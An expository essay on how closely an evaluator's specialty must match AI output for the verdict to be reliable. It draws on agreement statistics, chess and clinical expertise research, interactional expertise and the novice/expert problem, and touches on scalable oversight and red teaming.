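# How Narrow a Specialty Is Needed to Judge AI Output Reliably

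## What an evaluator does and what it means to scope expertise

AI evaluation means judging whether an AI system's output is correct, good or safe. Software can do part of this work, such as running code that a model wrote to see whether it works. People, called evaluators, do much of the rest, and AI developers hire people trained in medicine, law or physics to judge output in those subjects. Each subject divides into specialties. A cardiologist and a psychiatrist are both physicians, for example, but neither does the other's work. It is an open question how closely an evaluator's training must match an output for their verdict to be trustworthy. The answer affects whom developers hire, what they pay and how reliable their test results are.

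Suppose an AI system proposes a list of drugs and doses for a patient with heart failure, chronic kidney disease and depression. A cardiologist can check the heart drugs, a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) can check whether the doses suit the kidneys, and a psychiatrist can check the antidepressant. Even if each specialist finds no problem, the whole list may be unsafe, because drugs that suit each condition alone can do harm together.

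Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, counted such clashes across 12 clinical guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The drugs in the heart-failure guideline had 111 potentially serious interactions with one another or with drugs in the other guidelines. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. The heart-failure guideline explicitly discussed none of the 111. The study also looked for drugs that a second disease makes unsafe, or safe only at a different dose. It found ten such cases for heart failure and six for depression, all involving kidney disease. About 23% of patients with heart failure also have chronic kidney disease. It is not obvious which of the three specialists could confirm that the plan is right.

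### Three jobs

An evaluator's most familiar job is grading, which means reading an output and giving it a verdict or a score. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded the answers that five language models gave to 3,800 medical questions. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

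Other evaluators write the answer key for a test. In the simplest version, which Huyen describes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, fraud analysts label a set of transactions in advance, and developers compare a model's predictions with those labels. Where many different answers could be right, the key is a rubric, a written list of criteria. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians also gave 60,896 grades on 29,511 responses for HealthBench.

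Writing the key carries more responsibility than grading with it, because other people and machines go on using the key after its writers have left. A mistaken criterion affects every grade that relies on it, while a grader's mistake affects only one. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 rubric criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries.

The remaining job is red teaming, in which people search an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour before others find it. A red-teamer must come up with the requests, rather than being given outputs to judge, and must also recognise when a response is dangerous. When a red team finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the team may not have known what to ask.

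### Scope and its price

Scope is the range of tasks a project gives an evaluator to judge. It may be wider or narrower than the evaluator's specialty, which is a body of knowledge and practice narrow enough that its practitioners routinely do the same kind of work. The physicians in the German project had a very wide scope. Their questions came from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for a state examination, so they covered medicine at large. Eight of the ten physicians, however, list a neurology department as their affiliation. *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI models on women's health, has a narrower scope and a more mixed panel. Four to six experts answered each question independently, and the panel included gynaecologists, cancer specialists, fertility nurses and orthopaedic surgeons. The orthopaedic surgeons would be suited well enough to a question about brittle bones after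 menopause, but not to one about fertility treatment.

A project can scope expertise at three levels. At the field level, any physician may judge any medical output. At the specialty level, cardiologists judge cardiology and nephrologists judge kidney disease. At the narrowest level, each item or claim goes to someone who deals with that specific matter, such as whether a drug's dose is right for a patient's kidney function.

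Narrower specialties leave fewer people to ask. Becker's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties* gives 2024 figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC): 1,032,365 active physicians in the United States, of whom 40,780 are psychiatrists, 23,011 cardiologists and 12,623 nephrologists. Only 3,153 work in cardiac electrophysiology, the part of cardiology that deals with heart rhythm. About one physician in 45 is a cardiologist, and about one in 330 is an electrophysiologist. Specialties can be divided further still. AAMC's *Commonly Used Abbreviations* explains that the professional database behind these counts lists more than 200 specialty categories, some of which the AAMC merges to get its shorter list.

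Matching people to items takes most of the time. Somebody has to read each output, decide which specialty it belongs to and find an available specialist. Philipp and colleagues avoided this by assigning questions at random, most of them to two physicians. If they had wanted two matched physicians for each of the 52 specialties on Becker's list, they would have needed 104 people instead of ten. The treatment plan doesn't fall under any single specialty on the list. One physician could grade the whole plan, but a project that splits it three ways has to pay three physicians and whoever does the splitting.

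Experts who train AI models already earn high hourly rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, says pay on its platform averages more than $95 an hour. Condensed matter physics is at least as narrow as civil rights law, but its experts were offered less than half the attorneys' top rate. These rates are a poor measure of how much narrowness adds to the cost, since they also depend on what each profession earns elsewhere.

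### Agreeing and being right

A narrower scope is meant to improve an evaluator's judgement, which can mean improving its reliability, validity or calibration. Reliability is how consistently different evaluators, or the same evaluator on different occasions, judge the same output. Validity is how often judgements are correct, where the truth can be known. Calibration is how closely an evaluator's confidence matches how often they are right. An evaluator who claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts is well calibrated if 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, the evaluator is overconfident and will judge outputs that should go to someone else.

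Evaluators can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. Suppose three cardiologists each grade the treatment plan as a whole. Each checks the heart drugs against the heart-failure guideline, finds them in order and passes the plan. None of them thinks to check the antidepressant, which puts the patient at serious risk of bleeding when taken with one of those drugs. All three agree on the wrong verdict, and adding a fourth cardiologist with the same habits would strengthen the apparent consensus without making the plan safer. The same thing happens with AI judges. Huyen describes an experiment in which adding examples to GPT-4's instructions raised the consistency of its verdicts from 65% to 77.5%, but the researchers conceded that a consistent judge may just be repeating its mistakes.

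Disagreement between evaluators limits how valid their verdicts can be. If each output is either right or wrong, exactly one of two evaluators is mistaken whenever they disagree, so two who disagree on 16% of outputs must be wrong at least 8% of the time on average. High agreement, however, does little to show that the verdicts are correct. Researchers still report agreement, often because nobody has an independent record of the truth to compare the verdicts with.

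### How researchers measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate, because two evaluators who pass every output without reading it will always agree.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two evaluators each pass 80% of outputs. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass the same output 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of outputs by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, then kappa (κ) is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Under the interpretation in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 1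 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The physicians who graded the German answers had results close to those of this invented pair. Philipp and colleagues report average agreement of 84.1% and an average kappa of 0.612. Their kappa is higher than 0.5 because their verdicts were more evenly split between correct and incorrect, which leaves less room for agreement by chance. Comparing two of the models shows the effect of the split. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of verdicts about the weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of verdicts about the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was 0.618 for the weaker model and 0.656 for the larger one. The weaker model got only 13.6% of its answers right, so two physicians who marked nearly everything wrong would have agreed most of the time anyway.

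Kappa becomes hard to use when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 hospital-record extracts. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.027. On five other items every rater gave the same answer every time, and the researchers could not estimate kappa. The raters had almost nothing to disagree about in these extracts, so the low kappa is not a sign of carelessness, and the results don't show whether the raters could tell cases apart.

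"Chance" also has more than one definition. The worked example calculated chance agreement from each evaluator's own pass rate. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* sets out another definition, in which each evaluator tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement on a two-way verdict is always 50%. The invented pair's kappa is then (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68 instead of 0.5, even though their verdicts are the same. Kappas from different studies are comparable only when the studies define chance similarly and have similar mixes of good and bad outputs.

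Many researchers describe kappa values using bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses these bands but acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the invented pair, with a large number of outputs, that is 1 − 0.16 / 0.32, again 0.5. Alpha is useful because researchers can compute it for any number of evaluators and with some ratings missing, as happens when evaluators abstain. They can also count some disagreements as worse than others. When the German physicians rated each question as easy, medium or hard, Philipp and colleagues gave a disagreement between easy and hard four times the weight of one between neighbouring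 grades. Alpha was 0.598 for whether an answer was correct and only 0.208 for how hard the question was.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a scale, such as marks out of ten. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from a given source, usually the items rated. If the scores differ only because the outputs differ in quality, the ICC is 1. If the source is the evaluators, a high ICC is a problem because the score depends on who gave it.

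The item-based ICC has two common versions, which give different results when one evaluator is stricter than another. Suppose one evaluator gives three outputs 4, 6 and 8, and a colleague gives them 3, 5 and 7. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and comes to 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error and comes to about 0.89. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias between raters. The ICC also has customary bands, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* takes from Koo and Li: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

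For the three cardiologists who passed the dangerous plan, none of these statistics would have raised an alarm.

### The claim

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) considered systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They proposed studying oversight on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and the AI systems of the time fail.

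That design presupposes a specialist who can settle the matter. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, doubt that there will always be one. They argue that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, and that future AI systems will take on problems too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify. Put in general terms, the claim has three steps:

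1. Reliable judgement needs a close match between the evaluator's specialty and the output.
2. AI outputs increasingly exceed any one specialty.
3. Human judgement of those outputs therefore becomes unreliable.

"Reliable" here must also mean valid, or the three cardiologists would count as a success. Yin and colleagues assume that experts are narrow and build a statistical method on that assumption, so their paper does not test the first step. How much accuracy an evaluator loses outside their specialty is an empirical question, and the loss may differ between grading, writing answer keys and red teaming. The conclusion also does not follow from the first two steps alone, because several people, or one person with good tools, might be able to verify an output that no single person can verify unaided.

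A panel of one general practitioner and two pharmacists, for example, identified the 111 drug interactions using the standard British drug reference. The panel included no cardiologist, nephrologist or psychiatrist. Its members were looking up known dangers, which is much easier than deciding what the patient should take.

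## How far an expert's skill carries beyond the specialty

A skill is domain-specific if it works only in the subject where the person learned it. A cardiologist's judgement might be reliable for all of medicine, only for heart disease, or only for the kinds of heart patient they see every week. The narrower the range, the more closely a project has to match its evaluators to the outputs they judge.

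Psychologists study how far expertise carries by giving experts problems from outside their field and measuring how much worse they perform. They distinguish near transfer, between branches of the same domain, from far transfer, to a different domain. Far transfer is rare. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that chess players have no special memory for shapes and that their planning ability does not help them with the Tower of London, a standard planning puzzle. An old explanation from the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth is that a skill transfers only as far as the two tasks share components. For example, a pianist's grasp of music theory helps in understanding a violin concerto but not in playing one. AI evaluation mostly depends on near transfer, such as whether a neurosurgeon can judge an answer about paediatrics, because evaluators usually come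 from the same broad field as the answers they check.

### Patterns in memory

The leading account of why skill fails to transfer comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave two tasks to three players, ranging from a novice to a master. The players copied a position that stayed in view in one task, and rebuilt a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds in the other. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board and their pauses to work out which pieces each player treated as a group. The master's groups were larger, a result that other researchers have replicated several times.

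Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. A chunk is a small pattern, of at most five or six pieces in their account, that a player has seen often enough to recognise as one thing. Chunks help memory because a person can hold only a few items in mind at once, and a master can remember a whole group of pieces as one item. They also help in choosing a move. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) explains that some chunks come with information about which moves tend to be good in that type of position. A master can therefore see a promising move that a novice has to search for. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. In a later version of the theory, the chunks a player uses most grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Players cannot consciously inspect their chunks or templates,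 so a grandmaster could not write them out for someone else to use.

Physicians may store knowledge of diseases in a similar way. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe "illness scripts", mental scenarios of how a disease arises, what it does to the body and which symptoms follow. A few symptoms bring a script to mind, and the physician then looks for the others that should be there. Schmidt and Mamede also describe rival proposals, such as memories of individual past patients, and think several of these structures probably coexist.

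If expertise consists of stored patterns, experts' advantage should shrink when the patterns disappear. Researchers test this by shuffling the material, for instance by placing chess pieces on the board at random. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 24 studies, with 903 participants, of recall for shuffled chess positions, bridge hands, lines of computer code, musical notes and other material. Experts still tended to remember more, although many psychologists used to believe that masters had no advantage with shuffled material. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. Expertise therefore accounted for between 8% and 17%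 of the differences in recall.

Chunking explains why experts keep a small advantage on shuffled material. Some familiar patterns appear by chance on a shuffled board, and players who know more patterns notice more of them. Rival theories, which attribute experts' recall to grasping the position as a whole, do not easily explain the advantage, because a shuffled position has no overall meaning. The advantage was largest in music, at 0.69, probably because the musical material was less random. In one set of experiments, people recalled five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, whereas a shuffled chess position usually has 20 to 25 pieces on 64 squares.

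People who remember chess positions well also seem to play them well, though the two abilities are different. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* summarises a study of university students who were new to chess. Accuracy in rebuilding real positions was the best single predictor of a student's rating and explained 35% of the differences in ratings. Scores on a test of visual working memory did not significantly predict ratings. The correlation does not establish whether learning patterns improves play or whether students learn the patterns by playing well.

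### Chess players outside their openings

The clearest test of near transfer also comes from chess. Players specialise in openings, the first moves of the game, and the opening affects which positions they meet later. Two players can therefore be equally strong but familiar with different positions. Strength is also unusually easy to measure, because players have an Elo rating calculated from their results against one another.

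Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, recruited chess experts, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two openings. All of them recalled positions and solved problems from both openings, and from neutral positions that were hard to trace to any opening. Because each group's familiar positions were unfamiliar to the other group, if both groups did better on their own, neither easier positions nor a stronger group could explain it.

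Both groups did better in their own specialty. According to Gobet and colleagues, all but one player got their best results there. In both recall and problem solving, players inside their specialty performed at about the level of players one standard deviation stronger. That is 200 points on the Elo scale, and a player with a 200-point lead has about a 76% chance of winning a game. Chassy and Gobet conclude that a grandmaster outside her specialty would play only at the level of a master.

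This is a large loss, given that both openings belong to the same game with the same rules, but it is far from total. The average Elo rating is 1,500 and masters start at 2,200, so a grandmaster reduced to master level is still three and a half standard deviations above the average player. A project choosing between two equally accomplished experts should take the one whose specialty matches, but a much better expert from outside the specialty could be the better choice. Cardiologists have no comparable rating, and the size of the loss in chess is a poor guide to its size in medicine.

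Outside their own openings, the players also considered more alternatives and followed each of them less far ahead. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on general strategy. If evaluators change in the same way, a cardiologist reading the psychiatric part of a treatment plan might think of several possible errors without pursuing any of them far enough to confirm it. But the players were finding moves, and the skill of judging somebody else's move may carry over better.

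Part of the specialists' advantage may have been memorisation. Chassy and Gobet analysed 76,562 chess games from 2008 to see how long players kept to known opening moves, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 such moves, each useful in only one position. An outsider can look up similar facts in medicine, such as the highest safe dose of a drug, but would find it much harder to look up a pattern that the specialist cannot put into words.

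Some comparisons of specialists show no difference. Gobet and colleagues tested 92 students who mainly played either action or strategy video games, and neither group was better at spotting changes in images from its own kind of game. They sorted the students by skill using the share of games each student reported usually completing, which is a much weaker measure of expertise than a chess rating.

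### Knowing the topic and knowing the method

Professional work also requires knowledge of method, such as how to design an experiment or weigh a source, and this might carry over to other topics even when topic knowledge does not. Schunn and Anderson (1999) tried to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*.

Schunn and Anderson recruited four psychology professors who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the memory researchers averaged about 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5. Everyone had up to 40 minutes to explain the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their practice. The researchers offered two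 theories. One was that spaced practice ties a memory to more varied surroundings, so the surroundings at the test are more likely to match. The other was that the mind uses the gaps between repetitions to estimate how long it will need the information.

The participants tested the theories by designing experiments on a computer. They could change six variables, including the number of repetitions, the time between them and the type of memory test. The computer produced results from a built-in model of memory, so Schunn and Anderson knew the right answer. In that model, changing the surroundings between practice sessions made no difference, which ruled out the theory about surroundings.

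The professors who did not study memory did as well as the memory researchers, and far better than the undergraduates, on ten general skills, such as using the theories to plan experiments and backing conclusions with evidence. But they did no better than the undergraduates on three skills specific to memory research. For example, they often failed to choose practice gaps in the same range as the delay before the test, which mattered under one of the theories. Memory researchers also know that results often depend on the type of test, and the other professors were less likely to vary it. The table gives some of the results, with the undergraduates divided by their scores on a mathematics admission test.

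| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Higher-scoring undergraduates (14) | Lower-scoring undergraduates (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking general rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment in which nearly all answers were right or nearly all wrong | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
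| Correct conclusions about the effect of each variable | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

All four memory researchers concluded that the theory about surroundings was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did, including the other professors. So sound method did not guarantee a valid conclusion. The groups were so small that the 17% in the table is one person. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the memory researchers' overall lead on the three topic-specific skills was statistically significant. A social psychologist who graded an AI system's plan for a memory experiment would probably notice an unsupported conclusion but might well miss a badly chosen delay.

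Schunn and Anderson also describe two earlier studies with similar results. In 1993 Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those from outside sensory psychology worked as systematically as the specialists, and their designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. Other sensory psychologists rated the designs, so some of the gap may reflect the habits of the raters' specialty. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would raise crop production if they were the Soviet minister of agriculture. Political scientists who studied other regions took time to analyse the problem and proposed a few abstract solutions, as the Soviet specialists did, but only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument.

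The Soviet study also included chemistry professors, who did no better than undergraduates. Their scientific training apparently gave them little method they could use in political science, or they may have had the right skills but known too little about the subject to apply them. In either case, the method carried over between branches of political science but not from chemistry.

An expert with good method can sometimes reach a sound interpretation outside their specialty, given time. Wineburg (1998), in *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, asked two history professors to think aloud while they read seven documents about Lincoln's views on race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the American Civil War. The other taught American history but had a different specialty, and had not studied the period extensively since graduate school. The specialist set out the key issues after four minutes, and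 his colleague after 43. The colleague acknowledged confusion or gaps in his knowledge 21 times, against the specialist's seven, and referred back to earlier documents 20 times, against three. By the end, his interpretation was close to the one the specialist had started with.

The outsider kept a historian's habits of distrusting first impressions, putting off judgment and comparing each document with the others. When 14 college students training as teachers read the same documents in an earlier study, some took Lincoln's words at face value and others explained them by analogy with modern politics. But the outsider lacked knowledge of Lincoln's life and times. In an 1862 address to free Black men, Lincoln spoke of being "capable of thinking" as white men do. The outsider found the statement baffling, while the specialist took "white" to mean "free" and suggested checking whether abolitionists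 of the time wrote the same way.

Two historians are too few to show what historians in general would do, and Wineburg could not test the specialist outside his own period because both men were too busy. The task was also easier for an outsider because it supplied the documents he needed for comparison. A careful reader given only an AI answer about Lincoln with one false date would have nothing to check the date against. A project that allows ten minutes for each answer would also have stopped the second historian long before he understood the issues.

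Wineburg also recalls a case in which method mattered more than topic knowledge. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld gave a geometry problem to a number theorist who had not studied geometry for years. The number theorist didn't know where to start, but he improvised a solution. College students who knew more about the topic could not solve the problem.

### From one case to the next

Research on physicians suggests that skill is uneven even within a specialty. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied how physicians and medical students question patients and reach a diagnosis, hoping to find the reasoning process that makes an expert so that medical schools could teach it. As Schmidt and Mamede recount, both groups thought of one or a few possible diagnoses early on and then looked for evidence for or against them. The experts differed in thinking of better diagnoses.

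Elstein's group also found that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on another. Elstein called this content specificity, also known as case specificity. Later work by Eva, Norman and colleagues found it even between cases in the same specialty, and *Clinical Reasoning* reports inconsistent performance even between problems with the same diagnosis. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a method for presenting cases, gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between a physician's performance on one case and on another. Performance on one case therefore typically explains at most 9% of the variation in performance on another.

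Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, because one case is a very short test and a physician may get it right by luck or wrong through tiredness. The results for cases with the same diagnosis also suggest that missing knowledge of a disease does not fully explain the inconsistency. If it did, a physician who knew the disease should do well on both cases. The same disease can look different in two patients, and a physician may recognise only one of its forms.

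Either way, low correlations make it hard to vet evaluators. Suppose the correlation between any two cases is 0.2, and a project scores each applicant on several cases and takes the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k cases:

reliability = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)).

The reliability is 0.2 for one case, about 0.71 for ten cases and 0.8 for sixteen. If the correlation between cases were 0.1, the project would need 36 cases to reach 0.8. A sixteen-case test would sort applicants fairly well by their average ability, but it would predict their performance on any single item much less well. Under the same assumptions, an applicant's average over sixteen cases would correlate at only 0.4 with their performance on a seventeenth.

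A narrower title therefore does not guarantee competence on a given item. A cardiologist is more likely than a psychiatrist to handle a question about heart failure well, but a cardiologist who spends most days on rhythm disorders may still handle it badly. Splitting medicine into the 200 or more categories of the American physician database would not solve this, because skill varies between cases within a category. Specialists may also mistake an unfamiliar case for one from their own field. The German project described earlier let physicians abstain from individual questions, which accounts for variation between cases better than sorting by title does, provided that physicians can tell when to abstain.

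### The argument for general ability

Some psychologists think research on expertise gives too little credit to general mental ability. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, reviewed evidence on whether measures such as intelligence, working memory and processing speed predict performance beyond the beginner's level. They accept that domain knowledge matters a great deal. If general ability also matters, an able outsider might judge better than the chess results suggest.

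In games and music, general ability helps a little and specific knowledge helps much more. Across 19 studies of chess, cognitive ability correlated with skill at 0.22, while one study found a correlation of 0.68 for domain-specific factors. Among 263 players of the board game Go, general ability tests correlated with choosing good moves at 0.18, and tests of the same abilities using Go material correlated at 0.46. In a study of poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the differences in skill, and working memory explained another 7%. Among pianists sight-reading music, practice explained 45% of the differences and working memory another 7%.

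These figures may understate the role of ability. People who reach a high level in a demanding field tend to have high ability already, and a trait that varies little within a sample cannot correlate strongly with anything. Hambrick and colleagues give this as one of several reasons that studies of experts are hard to interpret. They find the evidence from ordinary jobs much more consistent, and conclude that cognitive ability predicts job performance even after extensive experience.

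Ability may also count for more when a problem is unfamiliar. In the Go study, fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, correlated at 0.27 with how well players chose moves in positions set by the researchers, but hardly at all with their rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that skilled players can steer a real game towards positions they know, which they could not do in the test. Evaluators, like the players in the test, have to judge whatever they are given.

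However, most of this research compares people within one domain and does not follow experts into another. It supports hiring able evaluators but does not show that ability can stand in for a matching specialty. In the poker and piano studies, working memory helped people about equally whether they had a lot of knowledge or practice or only a little, so it did not make up for a lack of either. Schunn and Anderson also found little sign of compensation. Their higher-scoring undergraduates averaged 728 on the mathematics test and the lower-scoring ones 586, yet the first group was only slightly better at the general skills of research. Both groups were far behind the professors, including those who had never done research on memory.

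## Whether judging needs as narrow a specialty as doing

The chess players and psychology professors were producing moves and experiments. An evaluator only has to judge someone else's work, which is often easier. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 can take 24 trial divisions, one for each prime up to 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A physician who would never have thought of a rare diagnosis may see that it fits once someone suggests it. If AI outputs are generally like this, a judge can have a broader specialty than the author would need, and one good general physician could check the whole treatment plan.

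The argument assumes that errors are visible in the output, that the evaluator knows what standard the output has to meet, and that the evaluator can follow the steps that produced the output. All three assumptions hold for the multiplication, but each fails for some common kinds of AI output.

Errors are easy to see when a program crashes or a column of figures doesn't add up. They are much harder to see when something is missing. No single line of the dangerous treatment plan is wrong, because each drug is a normal treatment for one of the patient's diseases. False statements of fact, such as the date in the answer about Lincoln, are also hard to spot.

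The standard for judging an answer is known for a sum or a fully specified program, but people disagree about it for policy advice, or for a treatment that relieves depression at the risk of bleeding. Even in technical subjects, specialists may share conventions that outsiders don't know. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives an example from a problem about semisimple Lie groups, which describe certain continuous symmetries. Mathematicians in that area customarily assume that these groups are linear, roughly meaning that matrices can represent them. Not all such groups are linear, so an AI checker that doesn't account for the convention can easily report the assumption as an error. A mathematician from another field might do the same and reject a sound proof.

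Most educated people can follow the steps in a tax return, but very few can follow those in a research proof. Some outputs have no steps to follow. If an AI system reports only that an X-ray shows no fracture, the evaluator has to read the X-ray themselves, which is the same job the system did.

### Talking competently without doing the work

Understanding a piece of work may not require the ability to do it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about that work with the people who do it. They think interactional expertise requires long immersion in a field's conversation and can't come from reading alone. In their view, managers of large scientific projects and many peer reviewers depend on it.

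Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested the idea with imitation games. A judge with some expertise sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares that expertise and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. In one set of games, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and the judges had great difficulty picking them out. In another, people without perfect pitch pretended to have it, and the judges usually caught them. Collins and Evans explain the difference by immersion. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, but few people hear much about perfect pitch.

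Collins then took the test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s but had never done research in their field. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered. Nine others in the field compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which set was Collins's, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

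The result suggests that someone can learn to discuss a specialty's technical questions without practising it. But it comes from one man and seven questions, and the judges were deciding who sounded like a physicist, not whose answers were correct. Collins also didn't have to find a mistake in a new calculation, which is closer to what an evaluator does. Interactional expertise also takes a long time to acquire, and his took about three decades. The people most likely to have it already are specialists who work alongside another specialty, such as a cardiologist who discusses patients with nephrologists every week. That cardiologist might be able to judge the kidney section of an AI answer without being able to run a dialysis unit.

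### Choosing between two experts

Somebody who cannot follow the steps can still try to judge the people who can. In philosophy this is the novice/expert problem, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined a version in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree. A manager with no medical training is in this position if a cardiologist passes the treatment plan and a nephrologist fails it. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

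- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and professional accreditation
- their interests and biases on the question
- their track records

Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help in deciding which expert to believe. Goldman presumes that a large part of any expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, which belong to the field and which the layperson cannot tell are true or false. The layperson can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. That warning applies strongly to AI systems, which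 write fluently whether or not they are right.

Extra experts add support for a claim only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a layperson starts with no view either way, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's verdict makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is correct. A second expert who independently reaches the same verdict multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Accreditation has a similar weakness, since Goldman thinks it ultimately rests on agreement with the people who award it.

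Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a layperson has. A layperson cannot work out when an eclipse will happen but can look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicted. An evaluation project can create such track records by including questions whose answers it already knows. The low correlations between physicians' performance on different cases suggest that it would need many of these questions, from the same specialty as the real items.

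*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this line of work, agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by examining the issue themselves, but argues for giving up the search for another way for them to choose. Goldman claims only that a layperson can sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert more than another. His criteria also offer little protection when all the experts are wrong. The three cardiologists who passed the dangerous plan, for example, agreed with one another, had excellent credentials and had nothing to gain from passing it.

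### When the evaluator is close to the work

Experts may be most biased, and have the most at stake, when judging work near their own specialty. Research funders deal with this constantly, because the people who understand a proposal best often work on the same problems as the applicant.

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl reported an experiment on this question in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They organised a grant competition at a leading research university and had 142 researchers each score 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. They assigned the proposals at random, so specialists did not systematically receive better or worse ones. They measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

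Evaluators gave lower scores both to proposals closer to their own field and to highly novel ones. A specialist may see more of a proposal's flaws, or may hold familiar work to a stricter standard. Boudreau and colleagues argue that evaluators' private interests don't explain the pattern. But they had no record of which proposals would have led to good research, so the experiment can't establish whether the harsher scores were more valid.

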